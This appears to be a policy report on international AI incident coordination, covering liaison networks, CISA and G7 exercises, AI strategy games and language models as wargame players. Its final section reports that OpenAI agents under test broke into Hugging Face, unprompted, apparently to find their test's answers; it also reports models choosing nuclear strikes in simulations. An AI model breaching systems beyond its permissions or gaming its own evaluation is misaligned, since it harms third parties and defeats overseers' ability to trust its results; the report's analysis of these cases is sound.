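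### A regional network of contacts

Six months before the Dalian exercise, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, proposed a regional AI crisis liaison network as a remedy. Tang described it as a technical hotline at an AI Safety Asia session during the India AI Impact Summit on 17 February 2026.

Tang would build it on two existing networks of cybersecurity response teams, the global FIRST and the Asia-Pacific's APCERT. Governments could widen their mandates, add AI specialists to them, or appoint separate AI contacts to work alongside them. Financial authorities have their own contact arrangements.

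Starting from existing networks has a political advantage because, Tang argues, such cooperation requires technical trust but not political alignment. APCERT has members from both China and Taiwan, and their engineers can exchange warnings about malicious software without first settling who governs what. AI Safety Asia adds that joint tests of AI models build this kind of trust, because regulators who have worked together find it easier to call each other.

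Cybersecurity teams look for intruders and software flaws, but there was no intruder in Dalian. This is a weakness of Tang's network, which would need contacts who understand ports, hospitals or power grids, or who at least know whom to ask. The Dalian taskforces similarly wanted their channel to reach trade officials, because an engineer can explain why the ships keep changing course, but someone with authority over shipping has to stop them.

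CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the US and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The investor Stephen Wu, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought its value would depend on how the text defined an incident and who sat at each end. The Dalian players found the same two gaps. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

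A channel between Washington and Beijing would also leave out most of the region. If American and Chinese routing software together blocked a Malaysian port, Malaysia would have to ask one of the two governments to raise the matter with the other. Singapore has an interest in a broader arrangement. Its Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, Tan Kiat How, called in September for common ground on incident reporting and for channels that stay open even when competition is intense. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that Tan did not think countries had to regulate AI in the same way to achieve this.

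The regional network could start small. Each economy could name one office that answers at any hour and has the right to question that economy's port authorities, hospitals and regulators. The offices could agree to warn each other about unexplained effects before the cause is known or the incident has been classified. PECC has offered to run recurring exercises, and in the next one, players could call these offices instead of people in the same room.

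## Drills by cybersecurity and financial authorities

The players in Dalian could not name a channel through which one country could warn another about an AI incident. Cybersecurity agencies and financial authorities have had such channels for years, at least for cyberattacks, and they run exercises to practise using them. In these exercises, participants mostly play the roles they hold in real life. An official who plays the central bank works there, so she knows which orders she can sign and whom she would have to contact.

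### CISA's two exercises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. In June 2024 it held what it calls the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system.

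The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies and foreign agencies, led the exercise. Participants came from the FBI, the National Security Agency and other federal bodies, and from at least 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several sellers of AI security software. SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* adds that foreign cyber defence agencies took part, but does not name them. This mix of participants was closer to that of a real response than in RAND's Robot Insurgency, where players wanted help from AI companies but none took part.

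The exercise was mainly about sharing information. A report on an ordinary break-in lists evidence such as malicious files and the internet addresses they came from. After an attack on an AI system, the useful evidence may be a strange request to the model or a change in its training data, and a company may not think to send either. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what the government, companies and foreign participants needed from each other, and how companies would handle an incident that unfolded in stages.

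CISA used the answers to draft an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. It then tested the draft in a second exercise, held in San Francisco in September 2024, with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were building AI into their systems. This order was sensible because it let the people who would use the playbook look for gaps in it, whereas RAND's games ended with players asking for playbooks.

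### What the playbook asks a company to report

CISA published the playbook in January 2025. Reporting under it is voluntary. According to its checklists, a useful report covers what happened, how the company noticed, which AI system is affected, what the attacker did, the effects and the company's response so far. The company also marks how widely CISA may share the information.

Members of the JCDC can send their reports straight to it, and other companies can use CISA's general incident-reporting service. People who find a software flaw that nobody has yet exploited use a separate process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, and the maker gets time to fix the flaw before the public hears of it. CISA's main tool for this is VINCE, an online platform, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

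The markings come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams in many countries use. Recipients must keep red information among themselves. They may share amber information only within their organisations and with clients who need it, green information within the wider security community, and clear information with anyone. Foreign agencies use the same labels, so they know how widely they may share a warning from CISA.

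A warning may not reach another country even when both countries use the same labels. Suppose an American company sells an AI assistant that schedules maintenance at power stations, and an intruder alters the assistant's instructions. The company reports this to CISA and marks the report amber. A power station in Ontario uses the same assistant, but CISA would need the company's permission before telling the Canadian authorities. The company might hesitate to give it because it has not yet told its Canadian customer.

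The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from certain lawsuits over threat information they share with the government or each other. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the law briefly lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. It now runs until 11 December 2026. A defence bill that the House of Representatives has passed would extend it through 2035, but the Senate was at an impasse over its own version in November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

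If the law lapsed, companies would still be allowed to report, but their lawyers would have a reason to review every report first, and the review could take longer than the attack. Even while the law is in force, its protection against lawsuits in the United States does not bind a court in Ontario.

### Fewer staff and more channels

CISA does not appear to have withdrawn or revised the playbook, but the JCDC has lost much of its staff. Cybersecurity Dive, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the government let a contract with the technology firm ICF expire in July 2025, and the number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to ten. The contractors had arranged meetings, written memos and maintained relations with other agencies. Only a few federal employees remained to deal with more than 100 agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its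 operations.

CISA as a whole also shrank, and in November 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House has announced more than 200 new staff and expects over 400 more. CISA promises to modernise exercises in its new strategy, which begins with a review of the agency's core services, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. Some of the people who practised with the playbook in 2024 have probably left, and their successors may never have used it, since CISA lists only two exercises in the AI series.

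In July 2026 the government added another channel, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which AI companies, banks, utilities and federal agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. One aim is to stop several teams from working on the same flaw (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Participation is voluntary. According to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, the early emphasis will probably be on financial institutions. Gold Eagle screens reports and opens cases in VINCE, so it supplements the older route for flaws. Industry groups say that it also depends on the 2015 law.

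In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). American companies must choose between several contacts, but a foreign agency that met the JCDC's staff at the exercise has a harder problem, because it may not know which of its contacts still work there.

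### An attack on every G7 country at once

The G7 is a forum of seven large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Cyber Expert Group coordinates cybersecurity policy for their financial systems. On 17 April 2024 the group ran an exercise for 23 authorities, including finance ministries, central banks, and supervisors of banks and markets. Private companies also took part.

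The exercise simulated a large cyberattack on financial firms and market infrastructure, such as payment and settlement systems, in all G7 countries. According to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector*, the main aim was to strengthen communication and coordination between the authorities. The exercise built on earlier simulations and workshops about responding to attacks, managing the recovery and communicating in a crisis.

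Of the exercises described so far, this one came closest to testing governance interoperability directly. Authorities from seven legal systems, each with real powers at home, had to deal with each other during the same invented crisis. RAND's European games involved separate national groups, and the experts in Dalian had no powers.

Attacking every country at once also made some things easier. No authority had to persuade another that there was an incident. If the attack had hit only Italian banks, the Japanese authorities would have had to decide whether it concerned them and how much staff time to spend on it. Authorities also had less reason to suspect that a partner was hiding something to protect its own banks. A second exercise in which only one country is attacked, and the other six doubt whether it concerns them, would better test the first hours of a crisis.

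The hardest cross-border decision may come near the end. Suppose attackers have corrupted the records of a bank in Toronto, and a clearing house in London has cut the bank off to protect everyone else. Four days later, the bank has restored its data from a backup and wants to reconnect. The Canadian supervisor is satisfied, but the Bank of England, which supervises the clearing house, must decide whether to accept the Canadian evidence or ask for its own tests. Those tests could keep the bank's customers waiting another two days. Regulators face the same question when they decide whether to accept foreign test results from a sandbox, but they have much more time to answer it. It is unclear from the public account whether the 23 authorities faced such a decision.

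### The planned exercises on frontier AI

G7 finance ministers and central bank governors decided at a meeting in Bangkok on 15 October 2026 to hold tabletop exercises on frontier AI. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the G7 deputies had been discussing the idea. A Japanese official quoted by the Indian Express said the exercises would test how well existing protocols work against AI-driven cyberattacks, and that the authorities would use the results to revise their manuals. Private financial institutions might join some of the exercises.

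The authorities had good reason to worry about speed. LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) warning that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw on or before the day it became public. In 2018 the share was about 20%. Authorities that wait for a public announcement before warning each other will therefore usually be late.

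Speed is also the best reason to repeat an exercise that the G7 has already run in a more general form. In an alert of 30 November, CISA described attackers' use of AI agents against American agencies and infrastructure. It found that the agents let attackers work faster and hit more targets but did not change their techniques, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. If so, the contacts and procedures from the 2024 drill remain useful, but the procedures may be too slow. Giving each authority three hours to confirm an attack could work well when an intruder targets one bank but fail if the same agents reach 40 banks in one morning.

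TecnoAndroid's *G7, esercitazioni anti cyberattacchi per le banche nell'era IA* divides the response to a cyberattack into detecting it and alerting others, isolating compromised systems, and restoring services from reliable data. It also cites an IMF study on the risks of many banks sharing the same software or supplier. One flaw can then expose all of them, and a test of any single bank would miss the combined effect of their failures.

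No exercise appears to have taken place yet. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported on 17 October that officials had not announced a date, and they do not seem to have announced one by early December.

### What finance has and AI developers lack

The finance ministers could plan a test because they already had protocols. The G7's digital and technology ministers were still working out such protocols when they met online five days after the Bangkok meeting. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that they discussed how to share information and respond quickly to cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks.

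| Preparation | Finance in the G7 | Developers of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standing contacts | An expert group linking the seven countries' authorities | Voluntary American channels, and an international network of institutes that test models |
| Shared protocols | Crisis protocols and common guidance | CISA's playbook, which other governments have no duty to follow |
| Legal powers | National supervisors can inspect firms and give them orders | Some in the EU, improvised ones in the United States |
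| Repetition | Routine exercises | Two CISA exercises in 2024 |

Contacts take little effort to set up and are easy to undervalue. The 23 authorities in the 2024 drill would need 253 calls to reach each other one pair at a time. A standing group replaces most of these calls with one message to people who know the sender. The institutes that jointly tested AI models also know each other, but their network exists to improve measurement, and nobody has made it responsible for answering calls at night or for stopping anything.

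The G7's financial authorities have also jointly published non-binding guidance, called Fundamental Elements, on subjects such as ransomware and the risks from outside suppliers. In a crisis, officials in Rome and Ottawa can start with what went wrong because they have already agreed what a competent bank should have prepared. There is no comparable guidance on what an AI developer should be able to do within an hour, such as find every customer using a compromised version of its model.

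Legal powers are harder to copy than a contact list. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can inspect it, demand records and order changes. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old, and the United States has relied on less settled methods. Its June executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing and provides for voluntary government access to models before release. Yet Gold reports that the White House has also imposed export controls against Anthropic, later lifting them, and asked OpenAI to limit a release. A French or Japanese authority that needed an American model restricted could not predict whether Washington would act or which method it would use.

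Financial supervisors can influence AI developers indirectly, through banks. A supervisor can require a bank to have a fallback in case its AI supplier fails, and the bank can require the supplier by contract to help during an incident. Britain and the EU also have laws that let financial authorities oversee some critical technology suppliers directly. Such oversight would help most with a model that many banks use, but it would do nothing for a hospital or port that uses the same model.

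Exercises need to be repeated because people change jobs and telephone numbers go out of date. The JCDC's two good exercises in 2024 built relationships, but the loss of one contract may have largely undone them by the following summer.

Financial authorities had a long head start, with years of attacks and a shared interest in keeping payments moving between countries. The G7 members are also allies, and their contact lists do not include China, the country that all four of RAND's Robot Insurgency groups most wanted to reach. AI governance could copy the format of the G7's arrangements fairly quickly, but building the kind of trust that G7 members have would take longer.

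### Failures without an intruder

Both CISA's playbook and the G7's plans start from an attack. The playbook follows US federal law, which defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers a system or its information "without lawful authority". The theft of a model would count, but the faulty update to the hospital dosing assistant probably would not, because everyone who touched the software had permission.

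LB.ua mentions two possible scenarios for the G7's exercises. In one, criminals use AI to strengthen a cyberattack, and in the other, they attack infrastructure connected with AI. Neither covers an AI system that does damage without an attacker, although The Indian Express reports that regulators have started to worry about rogue agents in finance.

A hypothetical case shows what such an exercise could add. Twelve banks in Britain, Germany and Canada buy the same AI system for detecting fraud. On the last working day of the month, an update makes the system treat a common type of salary payment as suspicious, and it freezes 300,000 of them. The banks' security teams look for an intruder and find none. Each bank thinks the problem is limited to its own software, and those that call the supplier's help desk have to wait.

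Financial authorities would probably handle this better than a cybersecurity agency. A bank supervisor's powers do not depend on whether anyone broke in, and 300,000 people without wages would get its attention whatever the cause. The G7's contacts could then establish within hours that three countries had the same problem. But staff who have practised only for attacks may spend the first morning looking for an attacker, or shut down healthy systems to keep out an intruder who does not exist. The G7 could test this cheaply by giving two groups the same opening scenario and revealing an attacker to only one of them.

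### What outsiders can learn from a confidential exercise

Organizers published the least about the exercises with the most realistic players. RAND and PECC reported what their players found difficult. HM Treasury's account of the 2024 drill lists the authorities' aims and the number of participants but gives no findings. CISA released scenarios and a playbook, but apparently no after-action report. Its press release on the first exercise quotes representatives of ten companies, who all described the exercise as valuable and mentioned nothing that went wrong.

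There are good reasons to keep drill results secret. A report that one central bank took nine hours to reach another would be useful to an attacker, and a report that a named bank could not restore its records might lead depositors to withdraw their money. Officials are also more likely to admit that they did not know whom to call if the admission stays private.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell a successful drill from a failed one. HM Treasury's statement that the exercise took place is good evidence that 23 authorities can arrange to practise together, which AI developers and their regulators have not managed internationally, but it does not show whether the authorities agreed on what had happened or acted in time. The playbook is slightly better evidence because CISA changed its procedures after an exercise, but readers cannot tell which parts came from the exercises without seeing the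 draft and the players' criticisms.

The authorities could publish some results without helping an attacker, such as the median time before all participants had the same account of the attack, or the number of procedures they changed afterwards, without naming any bank or country. Publishing these figures each year would show whether the drills were making a difference.

Countries outside the G7 have the most to gain from this. Attackers used AI tools against financial organisations in South Korea in late September and early October 2026, according to a CrowdStrike analysis described by TecnoAndroid. South Korea is not in the G7, so it has no automatic place in the exercises that the ministers agreed on in Bangkok a few days later, and no right to read the resulting manuals.

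## Intelligence Rising and what a game can prove

The G7's authorities published almost nothing about how their 2024 drill went. Much more is public about Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. Its designers have described the rules, written up 43 of the games they ran and listed many reasons to doubt their own conclusions.

### Four teams and a technology tree

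Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried the exercise in 2017, as role-play without fixed rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the structured game that followed. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play the American technology company Alphabet and its Chinese counterpart Tencent. In that version each team had two players, such as a president and a defence minister. An American player who wants China's help therefore has to get it from the players on the Chinese team, which nobody in RAND's Robot Insurgency had to do.

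Each round represents two years. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's slides for players of an online version, describes a game of four to six rounds, each lasting about half an hour. In each round a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and assigns all its AI researchers to projects. The actions can be anything the players think of, such as a law, a bribe or a naval blockade. If a team acts in secret, the facilitator works out the result privately and the other teams may never hear of it.

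The researchers advance through a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on earlier ones. An early language model, for example, attracts more researchers and makes possible both a product that adds to the team's budget and automated propaganda that adds to the team's "soft power". Teams also have military and cyber power. The final level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

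The facilitator settles uncertain actions with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent the team assigned to it. One unit gave a one in three chance of success, and four units gave about an 80% chance of at least one success, so teams had good reason to collect researchers.

A team wins by safely developing transformative AI, or by keeping one of its powers or its budget three points ahead of everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety work, so one careless team can make three careful ones lose.

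### What three facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. The evidence comes from three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the study.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking how much each of 11 themes featured, but the facilitators completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Before the study, Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then separately listed what policymakers should know about AI, what had recurred in the games and how running them had changed their own views. In a joint session led by Saeri, the three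 facilitators grouped their answers on virtual sticky notes and agreed on labels for the groups.

The facilitators wrote separate lists so that the first person to speak could not influence the others. But they had been exchanging experiences for years, and they acknowledge that their views are not independent. They also had no form to check their memories against for 26 of the games, and people tend to remember dramatic outcomes, such as a nuclear war, better than dull ones, such as a treaty. The study mostly uses words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts, and these are best read as the judgment of three experienced people.

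They remembered companies racing in almost every game in which research was public. The companies told governments how important safety was but put most of their own researchers into making AI more capable. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the country that was behind then attacked the country in the lead.

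Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Agreements negotiated in a hurry near the end mostly failed. The best outcomes came when governments built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification, or when players paused before the final level, which the facilitators admit may be less realistic.

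Regulation usually came late. Some government players were still dealing with misinformation while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or approaching transformative AI. American elections made long-term policy harder, particularly when a Republican president replaced a Democrat and dropped earlier agreements. But the facilitators noticed that even American players were poor at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

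The rules encouraged much of this behaviour.

| What the facilitators saw | Rules that encourage it |
|---|---|
| Companies race | Safe transformative AI wins the game, and teams must use all their researchers every turn |
| Governments regulate late | Companies' products keep creating problems unless governments act early |
| The runner-up attacks | Teams have military and cyber power, and a large lead in either can win |
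| Parties break treaties | The facilitator offers each party a secret chance to cheat |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players could still have acted early, so it is informative that they usually didn't. But the harm that followed came from the rules, and the game cannot show that late regulation would do similar harm in reality.

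The refusal to delay deployment is more striking, because many of the players already worried about AI risk. But teams usually refused near the end of the game, when a rival might deploy in the same turn and play would stop before anyone faced the consequences. If the organisers announced that play would continue for two more turns after deployment, they could see whether teams became more cautious.

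The facilitators also found that people playing the Chinese government were at least as careful about safety as those playing the American one. This is weak evidence of how the real Chinese government would behave, because most players were from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. A student in Oxford playing a Chinese official may agree to an inspection that a real official would have no authority to accept.

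### From a university project to Google DeepMind

Much of the work on Intelligence Rising began at CSER, a Cambridge research centre. The game now has five versions, including a board game and a role-play for senior decision-makers, according to the centre's page *Intelligence Rising*. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now owns the game.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. The study excluded games that used it. Comparing games with and without the tree would be useful, because if players acting as governments still regulated late when given a set of policies, a lack of ideas was probably not the main problem.

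*Science 2030*, by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, puts the number of participants at more than 250. That figure seems to leave some out, since the 43 games alone probably had more. Most had eight to 12 players, and the five at conferences had at least 20 each. The paper also describes a new game, also called Science 2030, which Google DeepMind designed with the charity to explore how AI may affect science and society. SXSW London's June 2026 session *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) presented the game, with speakers from Google DeepMind and a British research funding agency.

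Google DeepMind's staff know how an AI laboratory makes decisions, which should make Intelligence Rising more realistic. But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is one of the teams in the game, and an outside designer would be freer to write a scenario in which the laboratory hides a safety problem from the government.

### Why a game can mislead

Assumptions can come back as findings in any game. In Dalian, for instance, the organisers' script partly determined how soon players understood the cause.

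The choice of players can have a similar effect. All five of Intelligence Rising's conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where many people are already concerned about AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Like the analysts who made up most of Robot Insurgency's players, they could probably follow the technology better than most ministers, but they were poor stand-ins for a minister who first hears of the problem during the crisis.

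Players also risk nothing. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, observe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias towards action. A real government may wait a week for better information, whereas a player with two actions and half an hour to use them will normally take both. In research on nuclear deterrence, this bias could make war look more likely than it is.

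Games also can't be repeated exactly. More runs would average out some of the differences between players, but runs are expensive. League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately measure statistical significance.

Clients who pay for a game usually want a lesson they can use. About half of the 43 games were paid workshops, and the facilitator wrote the client a report for roughly a quarter of all the games. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) tells facilitators to end with practical next steps and decide who is responsible for them. This is good advice for a department that wants to improve, but it produces recommendations even when the discussion gave little support for them.

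Organisers can also have a lesson in mind. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, said he wanted the Trump administration to play Intelligence Rising so that it would realise the need for coordination on AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). He may be right, but a game run with that aim is not a neutral test of whether coordination is needed.

### What games are good at finding

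These objections mostly concern predictions, and they matter much less when the aim is to find a missing role or plan, because anyone can check afterwards whether it exists. The Australian guide suggests that if a player says "we would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. If officials from two governments are playing the case of the faulty dosing assistant, the facilitator can ask the same questions about the power to shut down the data centre.

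There is some evidence that role-play can also help with prediction. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people tried to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place, but groups that acted out the roles and interacted came much closer to the actual decisions. This supports giving China its own players, even imperfect ones, instead of asking an American committee to guess what China would do. However, the researchers could compare those forecasts with what had happened, and nobody can yet do that for a race to transformative AI.

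### An experiment with one fact changed

A game can also test a hypothesis if the organisers run it several times and change only one thing. Shamir and colleagues repeated their scenario in three countries, but the officials, laws and politics all differed. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games that came closer to a proper experiment.

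CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players' opinions of real countries would not affect the results. It then randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Their briefings were identical except that one group learned how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government, while the other learned only that it had such systems.

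Purple State escalated according to a script, whatever the players did. In the first round each player chose three responses to a crisis from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. In the second, Purple State struck two of the ally's bases. In the third, it carried out much larger strikes, including on Green State's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, players chose a military response, decided which part of Purple State's military network to target and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

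CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the mix or strength of their first responses, in their targets or in their estimates of nuclear risk. It did find a significant difference in the third round, when the players who did not know the extent of Purple State's AI chose more aggressive conventional retaliation, and some argued that a strong blow would end the crisis sooner.

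CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not affect how players managed the crisis, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. If seven of 14 players in one room had chosen a forceful response and 11 of 15 in the other, the gap between 50% and 73% would matter a great deal in a real crisis. In groups this small, though, it would not be statistically significant by a standard test.

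The finding that uncertainty about a rival's AI leads to stronger retaliation also needs caution. CSIS describes six comparisons, and even if AI made no difference to any of them, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one looking significant. Players in each room also talked to each other, so one persuasive player could have moved several votes. The finding is plausible, but other organisers should repeat it before governments rely on it.

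CSIS calls for more players, a wider range of AI levels and more people from outside the United States. The exercise's design is much better than its sample. The groups differed at the start in only one fact, so a repeat with 20 rooms could give a fairly clear answer.

### Can a score test a rule?

Most exercises test how people respond under existing rules. Auracelle AI Governance Labs, which offers simulations to governments and other clients, claims to test the rules themselves. *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), ITU's listing for a session Auracelle held with Bath Spa University in July, argues that tabletop exercises rehearse chains of decisions but that nobody checks whether a treaty clause or regulation works under pressure.

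Officials in two countries could follow every procedure on time and still fail to stop the dosing assistant because neither country's law lets them act on the other's evidence, a problem that a faster response would not fix.

In Orion, Auracelle's cyber simulation, a player responds to an attack over five turns, choosing from four responses in each. Orion scores the quality of the decisions, and the player needs 0.50 to win. A separate "master governance score" combines stress in four areas. According to Auracelle AI Governance Labs (2026), software has a weight of 0.40, while infrastructure and trust in suppliers have 0.25 each. If the weights add up to one, only 0.10 is left for governance itself, which includes who has the authority to decide and how well allies coordinate.

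These weights can determine which policy looks best. Suppose two response plans differ only in their effects on software and governance. Plan A leaves software stress at 0.3 and governance stress at 0.7, while plan B leaves them at 0.5 and 0.2. With Auracelle's weights, these areas add 0.19 to plan A's total stress and 0.22 to plan B's, so plan A looks better. If all four areas counted equally, they would add 0.25 for plan A and 0.175 for plan B, and plan B would look better.

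Auracelle says it calibrated Orion against laws and conventions such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The player's compliance rating rises with choices that meet legal obligations and falls with choices that ignore them. The rating measures how closely decisions follow the rules and the designer's model of good governance, but it doesn't test whether the rules work. For example, a player who met a reporting deadline would still do well even if the deadline came too late to help anyone.

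No validation of the scores appears to be public. Auracelle AI Governance Labs promises research users transparent and auditable methods, but on the same page it offers the full scoring method and parameters only under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers could test the scores by having people rate the decisions in a dozen well-documented cyberattacks without knowing how each ended, then checking whether higher scores went with less damage. If they did not, governments would have no reason to use the scores.

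A better way to test a rule is to vary it, as CSIS varied the intelligence briefing. Eight groups could play the dosing case, each with officials from countries A, B and C. In four groups, chosen at random, the law would require each country to complete its own tests before stopping the service. In the other four, a country could suspend the service for 72 hours based on another country's findings. The organisers would measure how long each group took to protect the patients.

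If the choice of law had no effect on speed, the probability that all four groups with the second law would be faster than all four with the first would be one in 70. With ten people in each group, the experiment would need 80 players, compared with 50 in Robot Insurgency. It would not show whether a court would uphold the suspension, or how often countries would suspend a safe service. The organisers could test the second point by repeating the comparison with a false alarm.

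### Language models as players

Studies so far suggest that language models do not play crisis games the way people do. They are still appealing as substitutes because eighty officials are hard to recruit. League and Dawson expect AI players to make hundreds of runs possible in hours, whereas human players would need months to complete dozens.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to a summary in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. League and Dawson report that in Payne's own simulated nuclear crises, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

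League and Dawson suspect that the games may cause some of this. They had models play two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's players chose from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves.

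Running a game more times does not remove a model's biases, because every copy shares them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. A model playing a German minister might similarly repeat what Germany did in a famous crisis, and a thousand identical answers would look like strong evidence.

Different companies' models also behave differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied nearly 32,000 decisions in a game where two players can both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. An organiser could therefore get a hostile or a friendly China depending on which company's model played it.

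*Not Yet* (2026) compared people and models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, in which players divide limited resources among several contests. The human strategies did better. The models' choices looked sensible but took less account of how opponents were likely to play, and the study concludes that models are not reliable substitutes for human subjects. Newer models may well win such a tournament, but that would not make them good substitutes for officials, because an organiser who wants to know what officials would do needs players who make the same mistakes.

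Organisers could still use models to draft messages, take notes or test a scenario for confusing instructions before 15 officials spend a day playing it. League and Dawson also argue that games should include teams of people and AI, because governments will probably make some decisions that way. In the dosing case, an official in country C might ask an AI adviser whether to trust the test report from country A. A game could show whether the official checks the advice, and whether officials in country A, using a different AI adviser, reach the same view of the report.

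## One real breach under several reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to their test. No human had told them to. The break-in did little lasting damage, but it gave governments a real case on which to test their rules, after exercises that had used only imagined ones. Officials in Brussels and California disagreed about whether their laws covered it.

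### Five days without a culprit

The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then made it public on 16 July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, reports that the company had brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was.

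OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by their own agents. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel login details found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

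The two announcements came five days apart, close to the week that RAND's Robot Insurgency players waited for an official attribution. In July OpenAI recognised, partly by luck, that the agents were its own, and chose to say so. If it had kept quiet, the police might have spent months looking for a human hacker.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. He could say this more easily about an American company he already worked with than a minister could about a laboratory in a rival country.

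### The authorities that acted

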